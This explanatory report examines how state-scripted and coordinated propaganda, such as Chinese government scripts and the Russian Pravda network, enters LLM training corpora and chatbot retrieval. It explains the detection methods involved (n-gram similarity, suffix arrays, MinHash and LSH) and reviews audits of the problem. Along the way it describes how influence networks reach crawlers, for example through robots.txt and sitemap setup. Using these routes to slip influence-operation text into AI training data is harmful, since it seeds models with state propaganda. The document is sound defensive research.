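# Detecting Coordinated and Scripted Text in Language Model Training Data

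## What is scripted text, and how does it get into training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train it on a pretraining corpus, a body of text so large that most of it has to come from the web. Software collects and cleans the pages. No one reads the whole corpus, and the developers know only roughly who wrote it.

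Some pages in training data share an author but carry different bylines. For example, a party office may write an article that dozens of newspapers print as their own, or a network of websites may publish the same claims in many languages. A model trained on such pages is exposed to one author's words many times. Researchers have therefore begun to search training corpora for such text, using methods that range from counting shared word sequences to analyzing writing style statistically. The text they can find depends on how pages get from websites into a corpus and on how they define "scripted".

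### From web page to training set

Most open corpora start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation whose crawler stores copies of web pages. Its archive for October 2026 alone holds 2.16 billion pages, which is still only a sample of the web. Common Crawl says the crawler favours addresses near the centre of the web's network of links and obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers where they may go. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the archive generally includes a random subset of a site's pages, and the crawler uses any sitemap (a machine-readable list of a site's pages) listed in robots.txt. Owners can therefore try to get a site into the archive by allowing the crawler and listing a sitemap in that file.

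Developers turn the stored pages into a corpus in three further steps. Text extraction removes menus, advertisements and page code. Quality filtering discards spam, pages that are very short or full of symbols, and pages in the wrong language. Deduplication finds copies and keeps one or a few of them. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with four well-known ones and lists deduplication in all five.

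Very little of the original crawl remains in the final corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives counts for a corpus that began as 104 Common Crawl archives. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) gives counts for a much smaller European Portuguese collection taken from the web archive Arquivo.pt.

| Documents remaining | Olmo 3 | Fine PT-PT Web |
|---|---|---|
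| Before quality filtering | 252.6 billion | 1.65 billion |
| After quality filtering | 38.8 billion | 731 million |
| After deduplication | 9.7 billion | 148 million |

Exact copies made up 67% of the documents the Olmo 3 developers had left after filtering, in part because Common Crawl crawls the same sites repeatedly. They then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those they started with.

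Deduplication makes scripted text harder to detect. If forty newspapers print the same article, a pipeline of this kind keeps one copy and discards the rest, along with the evidence that the article was repeated. The surviving copy may not be the original. From each cluster of near-duplicates (documents that share most of their text without being identical), the Olmo 3 developers kept the one with the latest crawl date, whereas the makers of *CORTEX* keep the earliest occurrence of each text. *Olmo 3* also cites earlier work in which a high number of copies was a weak sign of good quality, a measure that would favor an article a ministry had placed in forty newspapers. The Olmo 3 developers gave up that signal when they deduplicated.

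### Scripted, syndicated and coordinated text

Scripted text is text that a central author writes and others publish on instruction, often without naming the author. The best-studied case is the Chinese press. *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (Waight, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines scripted propaganda there as "the coerced reprinting of lightly adapted government-authored articles in newspapers". *Speaking with One Voice*, a brief on the study from SCCEI at Stanford University, highlights one of the study's examples, a factual report from May 2012 on heavy rainfall and the response to it.

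Syndicated text also comes from one writer and appears in many places, but each outlet chooses to print it, usually under licence. For example, an editor can run a news agency's account of a soccer match or print something else instead.

Coordinated text is the broadest of these terms and covers anything that several outlets publish under a common plan, whether or not the wording is the same. The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites in many languages, publishes text of this kind. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted more than 3.7 million articles in which the network repurposed material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels. A scripted article that runs in many papers is also coordinated, but a widely published agency story ordinarily isn't, because each editor decides independently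 to run it.

Whether a text is scripted depends on where it came from and why somebody published it, but software that compares web pages can use only their wording, dates and addresses. A state news agency might offer editors one story and order them to print another, and the two could read exactly alike. Waight, Yuan and colleagues were able to check their matches against over 1,000 leaked propaganda directives, but few people who examine a web corpus will have comparable evidence.

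In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for passages from state-coordinated media, their term for news that the state scripts or curates. They found matches in 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese-language documents. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, so blocking those domains would leave most of the copied wording in place.

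Scripted text can also be true, and it doesn't have to be persuasive. As far as anyone has shown, the rainfall report was neither false nor persuasive. SCCEI describes scripted articles in Chinese newspapers that carried case counts and treatment information alongside political messages during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Subject matter is a hint at most, since the researchers classed 40.6% of articles on diplomacy as scripted, but also 4.1% of those on everyday livelihood issues. Fact-checking and classifiers that look for heated language don't detect scripting, though they may be useful for other purposes. A fact-checker would pass many of these articles, and the classifier would ignore them while flagging an angry column by an independent writer.

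### How to count a detector's mistakes

Three measures describe how well a detector works. To see how they differ, suppose a collection of 1,000 articles includes 20 scripted ones, and a detector flags 30 articles, 15 of which are scripted.

- Precision is the share of flagged documents that deserved the flag: 15 out of 30, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of the documents sought that the detector caught: 15 out of 20, or 75%.
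- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent documents that it flagged anyway: 15 out of 980, or about 1.5%.

Half of the flags in this example are wrong despite a false-positive rate of only 1.5%, because unscripted articles far outnumber scripted ones. Calculating any of the three measures also requires a set of documents whose true origin is already known, which is hard to get when the only evidence about a text is its wording, date and address.

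### The DFRLab audit of Common Crawl

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026, provides the clearest evidence on what happens to such text between the web and the model. The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages from known Russian and Chinese influence operations, then tested whether a model could recite them. They used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that hasn't had the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, because that training tends to hide what the raw model has memorized. They gave it the opening sentence of a real article and compared its continuation with the rest of the article.

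Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the growth partly to how the network set up its robots.txt and sitemap, which made its pages easy for crawlers to find. Common Crawl (2026) points out that the latest crawl alone does not show how much of a site the archive holds, because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change. Even so, the rise is far too steep to be an artefact of counting. The 40,000 pages are only about two in every 100,000 of a single monthly crawl, but DFRLab worries that they are concentrated on a few subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy, where there may be little else to read.

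The audit could not test whether any model has learned from those pages. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed, so the researchers used older text instead, with mixed results.

In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article repeating a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and the model completed it almost word for word. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving is the likely reason. This is possible, but Meta deduplicates its data, and a pipeline like Olmo 3's would have reduced 17 identical captures to one. Copies and quotations on other websites, surrounded by different text, could explain the model's output at least as well.

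By contrast, the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any content from RRN ("Reliable Russian News"), a site belonging to the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023. Meta's filters may have removed the site, or the model may have trained on some of the pages, but with each appearing too rarely to be memorized. A model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not prove that RRN was absent from the training data.

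Most of the text from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, did not reach Common Crawl's archive. Glassbridge's pages load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser, but Common Crawl's crawler stores the raw page without running the code. DFRLab found no article text in any of the archived pages it opened, and the model could not reproduce the missing articles.

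Glassbridge sites also host paid press releases, which, unlike the network's own articles, do not depend on JavaScript. The model reproduced one of these almost verbatim, an advertisement from China's state broadcaster CGTN for a documentary on the Iraq War. It also gave the correct phone numbers and addresses of firms in other releases. Press releases normally go out to many sites at once, so the model may well have picked these up elsewhere. Even so, the advertisement got into the training data and the network's own articles did not, which had more to do with web design than with anybody's strategy.

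A model learns from an archived page only if a crawler can find and read the page, the text survives filtering and deduplication, and the model retains something from it. DFRLab's statement that training data "has already been compromised" is fair if it means that some state-backed text got in. But the audit reports individual articles and gives no rate for a representative sample, so it can't be used to estimate how much got in. It also tested an old model. Messing, a co-author of the 2026 study of state media, has since found that newer models complete state-media phrases at substantially higher rates than the models in that study.

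### Text learned in training and text found by search

A chatbot can also repeat a Pravda article that its underlying model never trained on. Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search the web while composing an answer and copy what they find into the model's working text. An operator can immediately block a website from the search results. Text absorbed in training, however, has already changed the model's internal numbers, and DFRLab considers full retraining the only fix.

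Most of the alarm about the Pravda network began with reports that measured chatbots' answers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots with questions about 15 false claims, asked in three styles, one of them deliberately manipulative. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim and 56 linked directly to Pravda articles. Those links are a sign of retrieval. One chatbot almost certainly retrieved the article it cited, which was dated 20 February 2025, because Sadeghi and Blachez published the report on 6 March, far too soon for a model to have been trained on the article and released. Answers that repeated a claim without a link could have come from retrieval or from training data, and the audit could not tell which. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and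 X* (2025) likewise looked for the network in chatbot conversations, not in any training corpus.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, challenged the NewsGuard result. They collected 416 answers from four chatbots and found that 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to Pravda sites, nearly always in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. They blame data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. This is a good explanation of the links to Pravda sites, but a weaker argument that nobody has managed to plant text in training data, because a chatbot's citations mostly reflect what its search engine found.

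The choice of questions seems to explain much of the difference between such figures. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites for chatbots to exclude. Such a list could work for retrieval if somebody kept up with the new domains that NewsGuard warns the network keeps adding, but it would not affect articles that a model can already recite.

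## How do shared word sequences reveal copied text?

Researchers have to compare wording to find a script pasted onto an ordinary website, because a list of known propaganda sites won't include that site. Two reporters covering the same flood may both write "heavy rain", but they will hardly ever write the same forty words in the same order unless one copied the other or both copied a third text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) relied on this regularity to search for repeated passages.

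### From word sequences to a similarity score

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. A program moves through the text one word at a time and records each run. "The river burst its banks on Monday night" has eight words and therefore four five-word n-grams, starting with "the river burst its banks" and "river burst its banks on". A text of L words has L − n + 1 such runs. The program usually converts the text to lowercase and removes punctuation and formatting first, so that the same words still match when only these details differ.

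Choosing n, the number of words in each sequence, requires a compromise. Broder pointed out in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) that if n is 1, a text perfectly matches any reshuffling of its words. A large n makes the score sensitive to small edits, because one changed word alters up to n of the sequences.

Five words is a common length for the sequences compared, but a single shared sequence of that length proves very little. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, compared ordinary human-written texts with a corpus of 360 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), after removing documents that overlapped heavily with those texts. At the median position in the texts, the six preceding tokens also appeared in the corpus in the same order. Evidence of copying therefore has to come from many shared sequences.

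Three measures turn the number of shared sequences into a score. Suppose a script has *a* distinct n-grams, a web page has *b*, and *s* of them occur in both.

- Jaccard similarity = *s* / (*a* + *b* − *s*)
- Cosine similarity = *s* / √(*a* × *b*)
- Containment of the script in the page = *s* / *a*

Jaccard similarity is the number of n-grams two texts share divided by the number found in either text. The cosine formula above is a special case for texts in which no n-gram repeats. The general formula represents the texts as vectors of counts, x and y, with one entry per n-gram, and the score is Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²). Containment, which Broder defined alongside Jaccard similarity, is the only one of the three measures that depends on direction. A page can contain all of a script's n-grams even if they make up only a small fraction of the page.

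### A script inside a longer page

Suppose a 500-word script sits inside a 2,500-word web page. The other 2,000 words are menus, advertisements and unrelated articles, and no five-word sequence occurs twice on the page. The script has 496 five-word sequences and the page has 2,496, including all 496 from the script. Jaccard similarity is 496 / 2,496, or about 0.20. Cosine similarity is 496 / √(496 × 2,496), or about 0.45. Containment of the script in the page is 496 / 496, or 1.

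Flagging every page with a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 easily catches this one, but the same cut-off for Jaccard similarity just misses it, because the unrounded value is 0.199. Lee and colleagues, who were looking for near-duplicates of whole documents, required a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, far higher than this page's value. Pages like this can therefore remain after deduplication that removes plain reprints.

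The same arithmetic gives the scores for other ways in which a page might carry the 500-word script:

| What the page carries | Page length in words | Jaccard | Cosine | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole script and nothing else | 500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The whole script | 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| The whole script | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| A 227-word passage from it | 2,500 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
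| A 104-word passage from it | 500 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When a page contains the whole script, Jaccard similarity is *a* / *b* and cosine similarity is the square root of *a* / *b*. At a cut-off of 0.2, a page can therefore be up to about 25 times as long as the script and still match under cosine similarity, but only about five times as long under Jaccard similarity.

Because of this tolerance, the last three pages in the table have nearly the same cosine similarity, although one reproduces the entire script and another only a fifth of it. Containment separates them, but it ignores the rest of the page, so a one-sentence notice scores 1 on any page that quotes it. Someone also has to decide beforehand which of the two texts is the script.

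### Searching with and without known scripts

That decision is easy for a researcher who has a reference set, a collection of texts known or believed to be scripted. The program compares each page in the corpus with the reference set, and each match points to a particular script. This method can't detect scripts that are missing from the set.

Without a reference set, the researcher has to compare the corpus with itself. Comparing 190 million pages with 600,000 known scripts involves about 114 trillion pairs, whereas comparing the pages with one another involves about 18 quadrillion. Programs take shortcuts in both cases, but the second is still a much bigger job.

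The larger problem is that such a search also turns up templates and republished articles. Broder reported that grouping over 30 million web pages from the AltaVista search engine, with a Jaccard cut-off of 0.5, put about 12.3 million of them in a group with at least one other page. Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurred 61,036 times in C4, a widely used training corpus. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 came from templates, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the cities and dates. In two news collections, many of the repeats were the same article on several news sites. For example, two copies of a story about New York officials differed only in whether they opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." or "(AP)".

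None of this is scripted text in the sense used here. A search for unknown copies lists everything that repeats, and most repetition on the web has an ordinary commercial or technical explanation. The list is still useful because it's the only way to find a script that no one has yet identified, but someone must use other evidence to separate scripts from the rest.

### Exact search across a whole corpus

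The three measures compare documents, while other tools ignore document boundaries and search the whole corpus for an exact string of words. Most of these tools use a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there.

For example, the suffixes of "banana", the strings that run from some letter to the end, are *banana*, *anana*, *nana*, *ana*, *na* and *a*. In alphabetical order they become *a*, *ana*, *anana*, *banana*, *na*, *nana*, and the array stores the starting position of each: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2, counting from zero. Sorting puts the suffixes that begin with "ana" side by side, so a program can count how often "ana" occurs by finding the two ends of that block. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, and about 40 halvings are enough for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

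Liu and colleagues built such an index, infini-gram, over 5 trillion tokens of open training data. On a 1.4-trillion-token part of that data, it counted a sequence of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. The index for that part takes up 10 terabytes, considerably more than the text itself. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a compressed relative of the suffix array to shrink the index to 44% of the size of the text. It made 46 terabytes of text searchable, including three complete Common Crawl archives from early 2025, but searches were slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds to count a short string and up to 25 seconds to count one of 1,000 characters.

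Matching shared word sequences is useful for finding scripted text mainly because it works on pages of any length. An investigator who has one suspicious sentence can count its appearances and retrieve the pages that contain it, whether each page has 500 words or 50,000, without having the complete script.

Suffix arrays also help when the investigator has no sentence to start from. Repeated passages sit next to each other in the sorted list, so a program can find them by reading the list once and noting neighbours that begin with the same long string. Lee and colleagues set the minimum length at 50 tokens. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common, but they found no false positives when they checked 25-token matches by hand, and they then doubled that length for safety. By this standard, repeated passages contained 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in RealNews, a corpus of news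 articles. The high figure for news is unsurprising because newspapers print so much agency copy.

Exact search can also start from a model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models, describes OLMoTrace, which finds the longest stretches of that output that occur word for word in the training data.

Xu and colleagues used their index to check whether questions from well-known AI tests had leaked into web crawls, a problem that closely resembles script detection. They cut each test item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated the share that occurred at least once in the corpus. They classed items below 20% as clean and items at 80% or more as "dirty". This is containment, with the test items as the reference set and the whole corpus, rather than a single page, as the container. A researcher could run the same check on a suspected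 script, but a high score would not necessarily mean that any page had copied it. If the script consists largely of official formulas, each string might appear on a different page.

All of these tools depend on identical wording, and a suffix array cannot return a document that lacks the search term. To reach more documents, *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest synonyms and related terms. This raised the share of relevant documents the search could match from about 70% to 85% on one benchmark. But the expanded terms matched about 3.8 million documents per query, of which only about 228 were relevant, so the system needs several rounds of filtering. This method is good for collecting pages on a subject, but it offers no evidence that one page copied another.

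*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) stays closer to the original wording, matching text that keeps the same word order but may substitute words with similar meanings. On a 1.4-trillion-token corpus, 95% of these searches finished within 0.28 seconds, and exact searches took under a millisecond.

### The search of CulturaX

In the first of the six studies in their 2026 *Nature* paper, Waight and colleagues used a two-part reference set to find state-coordinated media in CulturaX. The first part, which represents covert state intervention, was 530,694 newspaper articles (423,134 after cleaning and deduplication) that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The second was 198,872 articles (198,693 after cleaning) from Xuexi Qiangguo, an openly official app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and distributes approved material from official sources.

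They compared these articles with the 189,486,611 documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *CulturaX*, built the corpus from mC4 and four releases of OSCAR, all derived from Common Crawl, then removed near-duplicates and repeated web addresses.

Chinese is written without spaces, so the researchers first used a program to divide the text into words. According to the project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, they then broke each document into five-word sequences, calculated its cosine similarity to the articles in both sets and kept the highest score. They counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. They chose this low cut-off because web pages contain so much extraneous material, as in the worked example above.

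Two research assistants tested the cut-off by reading a random sample of pairs from different bands of similarity. Each pair consisted of a CulturaX document and a scripted article, and the assistants judged whether the overlap pointed to copying, either from one text to the other or from a shared source. In the band from 0.2 to 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% of pairs and the other in 94.8%, and both figures rose in the higher bands. The two agreed on 88.2% of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.66. That is respectable but not outstanding, because the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 65% of pairs.

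The check supports the claim that matched pages contain copied text. Even if every match fell in the lowest band and the stricter assistant was always right, roughly 2.7 million of the 3.1 million matches would still contain copied text. However, the assistants did not look at any pairs involving Xuexi Qiangguo, and the researchers expected similar results for those. The check also does not measure recall, because nobody knows how many pages with copied passages scored below 0.2.

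### How large is 1.64%?

The 3.1 million matches make up 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents containing keywords for political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, and was highest for those mentioning plenums of the party's Central Committee. Documents that mentioned soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

The choice of keywords may explain part of this pattern. A page counted as being about a plenum only if it contained the Chinese terms for "Communist Party", "Central Committee" and "plenary session". A page with all three probably gives the official name of a meeting, and may well quote its official communiqué. The 24% figure fairly describes training text about plenums, but it isn't a reliable estimate for Chinese political writing in general.

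The overall match rate also needs a comparison, since any large reference set will match some documents. In the more striking of two comparisons that Waight and colleagues offer, matched documents are about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own web addresses. But this compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site, and Wikipedia's text also circulates widely on other sites.

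The second, much fairer comparison used 745,640 Chinese Wikipedia articles. With the same matching procedure and cut-off, these articles matched 0.13% of CulturaX. State-coordinated media matched about 12 times as many documents, even though that set was smaller, with 621,827 articles after cleaning. Differences in article length could still affect the ratio, because cosine similarity depends on length, but they would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

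Match rates depend on the size and content of the reference set. When the researchers instead used 7.2 million articles from the state news agency Xinhua and about 90,000 transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, they found higher match rates in a test on 5% of CulturaX, including for soccer and weather. Political keywords again stood out. Because Xinhua publishes a great deal of routine news, this larger set helps check the pattern but does not give a better estimate of scripting.

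### Reprints, passages and stock phrases

Waight and colleagues conclude in their supplementary material that most matched documents are not reprints and share only some passages with the state-coordinated article. The 1.64% figure is therefore not the share of Chinese web pages that are government scripts.

Few of the matches appear to have been complete copies. The research assistants judged whether the two texts in each pair had the same main subject. In every band of similarity, the most common answer was that there was no single subject to compare, typically because the CulturaX page combined several items. Agreement on this question was weaker, at 75% with a kappa of 0.55. The distribution of cosine scores among the matches was also consistent with few complete copies. Most matches came from outside the known government and news domains, so much of the wording had spread beyond the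 outlets that receive scripts.

The researchers therefore propose that matching text enters the corpus in two ways. Some pages in Common Crawl come from outlets that are required to carry scripts. More often, they think, the writers have used standardized official language, which "can thereby spread even without explicit top-down coordination". A county office that describes a meeting in the approved phrases, or a student who pastes those phrases into an essay, could produce a match without being instructed to use them.

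The study is good evidence that wording found in state-coordinated media is common in Chinese training data, especially in text about politics. It doesn't show that 1.64% of the documents are scripted. The proportion of scripted words is probably lower still. For example, the 227-word passage in the table above is enough for a match but makes up only 9% of its page. A match also doesn't establish who wrote the words first, since a script and a web page may both quote the same law or speech.

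Other errors lead to undercounting. The reference sets cover only part of what the Chinese state scripts or curates, so the researchers regard their match rate as too low. The earlier deduplication of CulturaX will also have removed many simple reprints while leaving pages that mix a scripted passage with other material. This may be one reason so few of the surviving matches look like reprints.

The conclusion that most matches share only passages is also less certain. A composite page has no single subject even if one of its items is a complete script, and its cosine similarity will be low because the page is long. The 10,000-word page in the table would count as a weak match, although it reproduces every word of the script. Calculating containment for the 3.1 million matches would help separate such pages from those that borrow only a few official phrases.

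## How does MinHash search billions of pages, and what does it miss?

A search without a reference set has to compare the corpus with itself, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of documents. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 5 billion documents, which has about 12.5 quintillion pairs. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair among 3 million Common Crawl pages, which took five days on a 32-core machine. At that rate, comparing every pair among 5 billion documents would take about 38,000 years.

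Nearly all of that time would go to comparing pages that have nothing in common. To avoid this, developers combine MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers, with locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which uses those numbers to pick out the few pairs worth comparing. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on a rival method that finds only exact copies, describes this combination as still the dominant method for pretraining corpora. On the same 3 million pages, IBM's version took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates that the exhaustive comparison found.

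### From a document to a signature

Broder proposed MinHash in the same 1997 paper that defined containment. A program breaks the document into n-grams, usually called shingles in this literature. It applies a hash function to each one, which is a fixed rule that turns any string into a random-looking number and always gives the same number for the same string. The program keeps only the smallest number. It repeats this with more hash functions, and the list of smallest numbers is the document's signature.

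The sentences "Heavy rain closed the coast road" and "Heavy rain closed the coast railway" each have four three-word shingles. Of the five different shingles in total, three appear in both sentences, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The hash values below are invented.

| Shingle | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy rain closed | both | 71 | 12 | 58 |
| rain closed the | both | 24 | 90 | 83 |
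| closed the coast | both | 55 | 47 | 36 |
| the coast road | first only | 62 | 33 | 9 |
| the coast railway | second only | 38 | 68 | 77 |
| Minimum, first sentence | | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Minimum, second sentence | | 24 | 12 | 36 |

The two signatures agree in two places out of three, which gives an estimated similarity of 0.67. With more hash functions the estimate would settle at 0.6, for the following reason. Each hash function in effect shuffles the five shingles into a random order, and any of the five is equally likely to come first. If the first one occurs in both sentences, it is the minimum for both, and the signatures agree. If it occurs in only one, the other sentence must have a different minimum, and they disagree. Three of the five shingles occur in both sentences, so the chance of agreement is 3/5. For any two documents, it is the number of shared shingles divided by the number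 found in either, which is the definition of Jaccard similarity. (Two different shingles can receive the same number, but with long hash values this is too rare to matter.)

The estimate improves slowly as the signature grows. Its standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k) for true similarity J and k hash functions. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a Somali web corpus, calculates this as about 0.06 for 64 functions and a similarity of 0.5. Bore and colleagues use 112 functions and store each minimum in 32 bits, so every signature takes up 448 bytes, regardless of the document's length.

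### How banding chooses the pairs

Short signatures make each comparison faster, but *LSHBloom* (2024) points out that comparing every signature with every other still takes time that grows with the square of the number of documents. LSH avoids this by cutting each signature into b bands of r numbers. For each band, the program sorts documents into a separate set of buckets, and two documents share a bucket only if all r numbers in that band match. Documents that share at least one bucket become a candidate pair, and the program ignores all other pairs.

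The probability of becoming a candidate follows from the similarity s in four steps:

- One position of the two signatures agrees with probability s.
- All r positions in a band agree with probability sʳ.
- A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.
- At least one band matches with probability 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

Penedo and colleagues use 14 bands of 8 hashes, computed on five-word shingles. For two documents with a similarity of 0.8, a given band matches with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.168. The probability that no band matches is 0.832¹⁴, or about 0.076, so the pair becomes a candidate about 92% of the time. The table compares this setting with a much more lenient one, 15 bands of 2.

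| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 | 15 bands of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 0.8 | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 56% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 99% |
| 0.23 | 1 in 9,000 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 1 in 1.8 billion | 4% |

The probability climbs steeply around s = (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.72 for the first setting and 0.26 for the second. FineWeb2's setting therefore finds nearly complete copies well but misses almost all pairs with a similarity of 0.23, about the average for reprinted wire stories.

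The lenient setting, 15 bands of 2, finds more than half of such pairs, and its signatures are shorter, with 30 numbers instead of 112. But it also produces many more false candidates. The Chinese part of CulturaX contains about 18 quadrillion pairs of documents. If one pair in a thousand had a similarity of 0.05, perhaps because both pages carry the same menu, the lenient setting would select about 660 billion of these pairs as candidates, while 14 bands of 8 would select about 10,000. A second check could reject the false candidates, but it would have to run 660 billion times.

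### Settings in current pipelines

Most developers choose strict settings because they want to remove redundant pages without losing distinct ones. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which merges several multilingual corpora, also uses 14 bands of 8, but on runs of five characters. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 bands of 13 for web pages about mathematics. *SomaliWeb v1* has the most lenient band settings of the group. The percentages below are calculated from the formula.

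| Corpus | Shingle | Bands | At 0.8 | At 0.5 | At 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | 5 words | 14 of 8 | 92% | 5% | 1 in 9,000 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 5 words | 8 of 8 | 77% | 3% | 1 in 16,000 |
| Nemotron-CC-Math | 24 characters | 20 of 13 | 68% | 0.2% | 1 in 10 million |
| SomaliWeb v1 | 3 words | 16 of 4 | 99.98% | 64% | 4% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the similarity between two pages depends on the shingles used. A small edit lowers the score more when the shingles are long. Short runs of characters also recur in unrelated texts, so a similarity of 0.8 with five-character shingles is weaker evidence of copying than 0.8 with five-word shingles.

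Pipelines also differ in how they treat candidate pairs. *SomaliWeb v1* calculates each pair's exact Jaccard similarity and rejects pairs below 0.8, so its bands can be lenient. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* applies the same cut-off to the similarity estimated from the signatures. *Fine PT-PT Web* describes the four stages of Datatrove, a widely used program that clusters pages as duplicates if they share a bucket, without first checking their similarity. Clustering can also chain pages together. If page A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C have little in common.

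The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, describes the most elaborate check. The developers first remove exact copies, then use MinHash and LSH to find pairs of possible duplicates, and finally calculate each pair's edit distance. This is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one document into the other, adjusted for length. Unlike Jaccard similarity, it reflects word order throughout the document. It is slow to calculate, so for some very long documents and highly repetitive clusters the developers skip this step and remove the lower-ranked document without full verification. They say they accept some false positives in exchange for speed and recall, but they do not report rates for false positives or missed duplicates.

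The skipped cases are a problem for someone looking for scripts, because a press release that hundreds of sites carry forms the kind of repetitive cluster that may escape the edit-distance check. The check makes the flagged pairs more reliable, but it can't recover pairs that banding never proposed.

Some pipelines preserve evidence of repetition. Penedo and colleagues record how many documents were in each cluster before they removed all but one, and *Fine PT-PT Web* lets users keep every copy with its cluster's number and size. An investigator could use these records to find an article that appeared in forty places, if the copies were similar enough to be clustered.

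### Shards and growing corpora

Even with banding, the index for a large corpus can be far too big for an ordinary server's memory. *LSHBloom* puts the conventional index for 5 billion documents at 277 terabytes. Yang, Aldape and Millidge (2026), in *PUFFER*, measured about 6.5 kilobytes per document in their test, which would come to roughly 33 terabytes for 5 billion documents.

One approach is to divide the corpus into shards and deduplicate each separately. *Olmo 3* describes using 32 shards for the MinHash stage. Its developers had already removed exact copies across the whole corpus, but two copies with different headers would be compared only if they fell into the same shard. If forty newspapers ran an article with small differences and the copies were scattered at random, about 23 shards would receive at least one, so about 23 copies would remain even if detection within each shard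 were flawless.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) shows how large this effect can be. It ran MinHash over entire corpora that had already been deduplicated. It found nothing more to remove in the official release of RefinedWeb, a web corpus whose makers seem to have processed it in one piece. It could have removed another 45% of the documents from its own copy, which had been deduplicated with the same methods but in 16 shards. The figure for its main corpus was 85%, although the first pass there had also used a different kind of duplicate test.

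Yang and colleagues at the company Zyphra avoid shards by keeping the index on disk. Their system, PUFFER, reduces each band to a single 64-bit key and stores the keys in sorted lists. When a new batch of documents arrives, PUFFER looks up the batch's keys, removes any document that shares a key with an earlier one, and adds the batch's keys to the index. With 16 bands, the index takes 128 bytes per document, so 5 billion documents would need 640 gigabytes. Indexing a billion documents took about 1.75 hours, not counting the time to compute the keys. A complete run over 2.5 billion documents took about five hours on eight machines.

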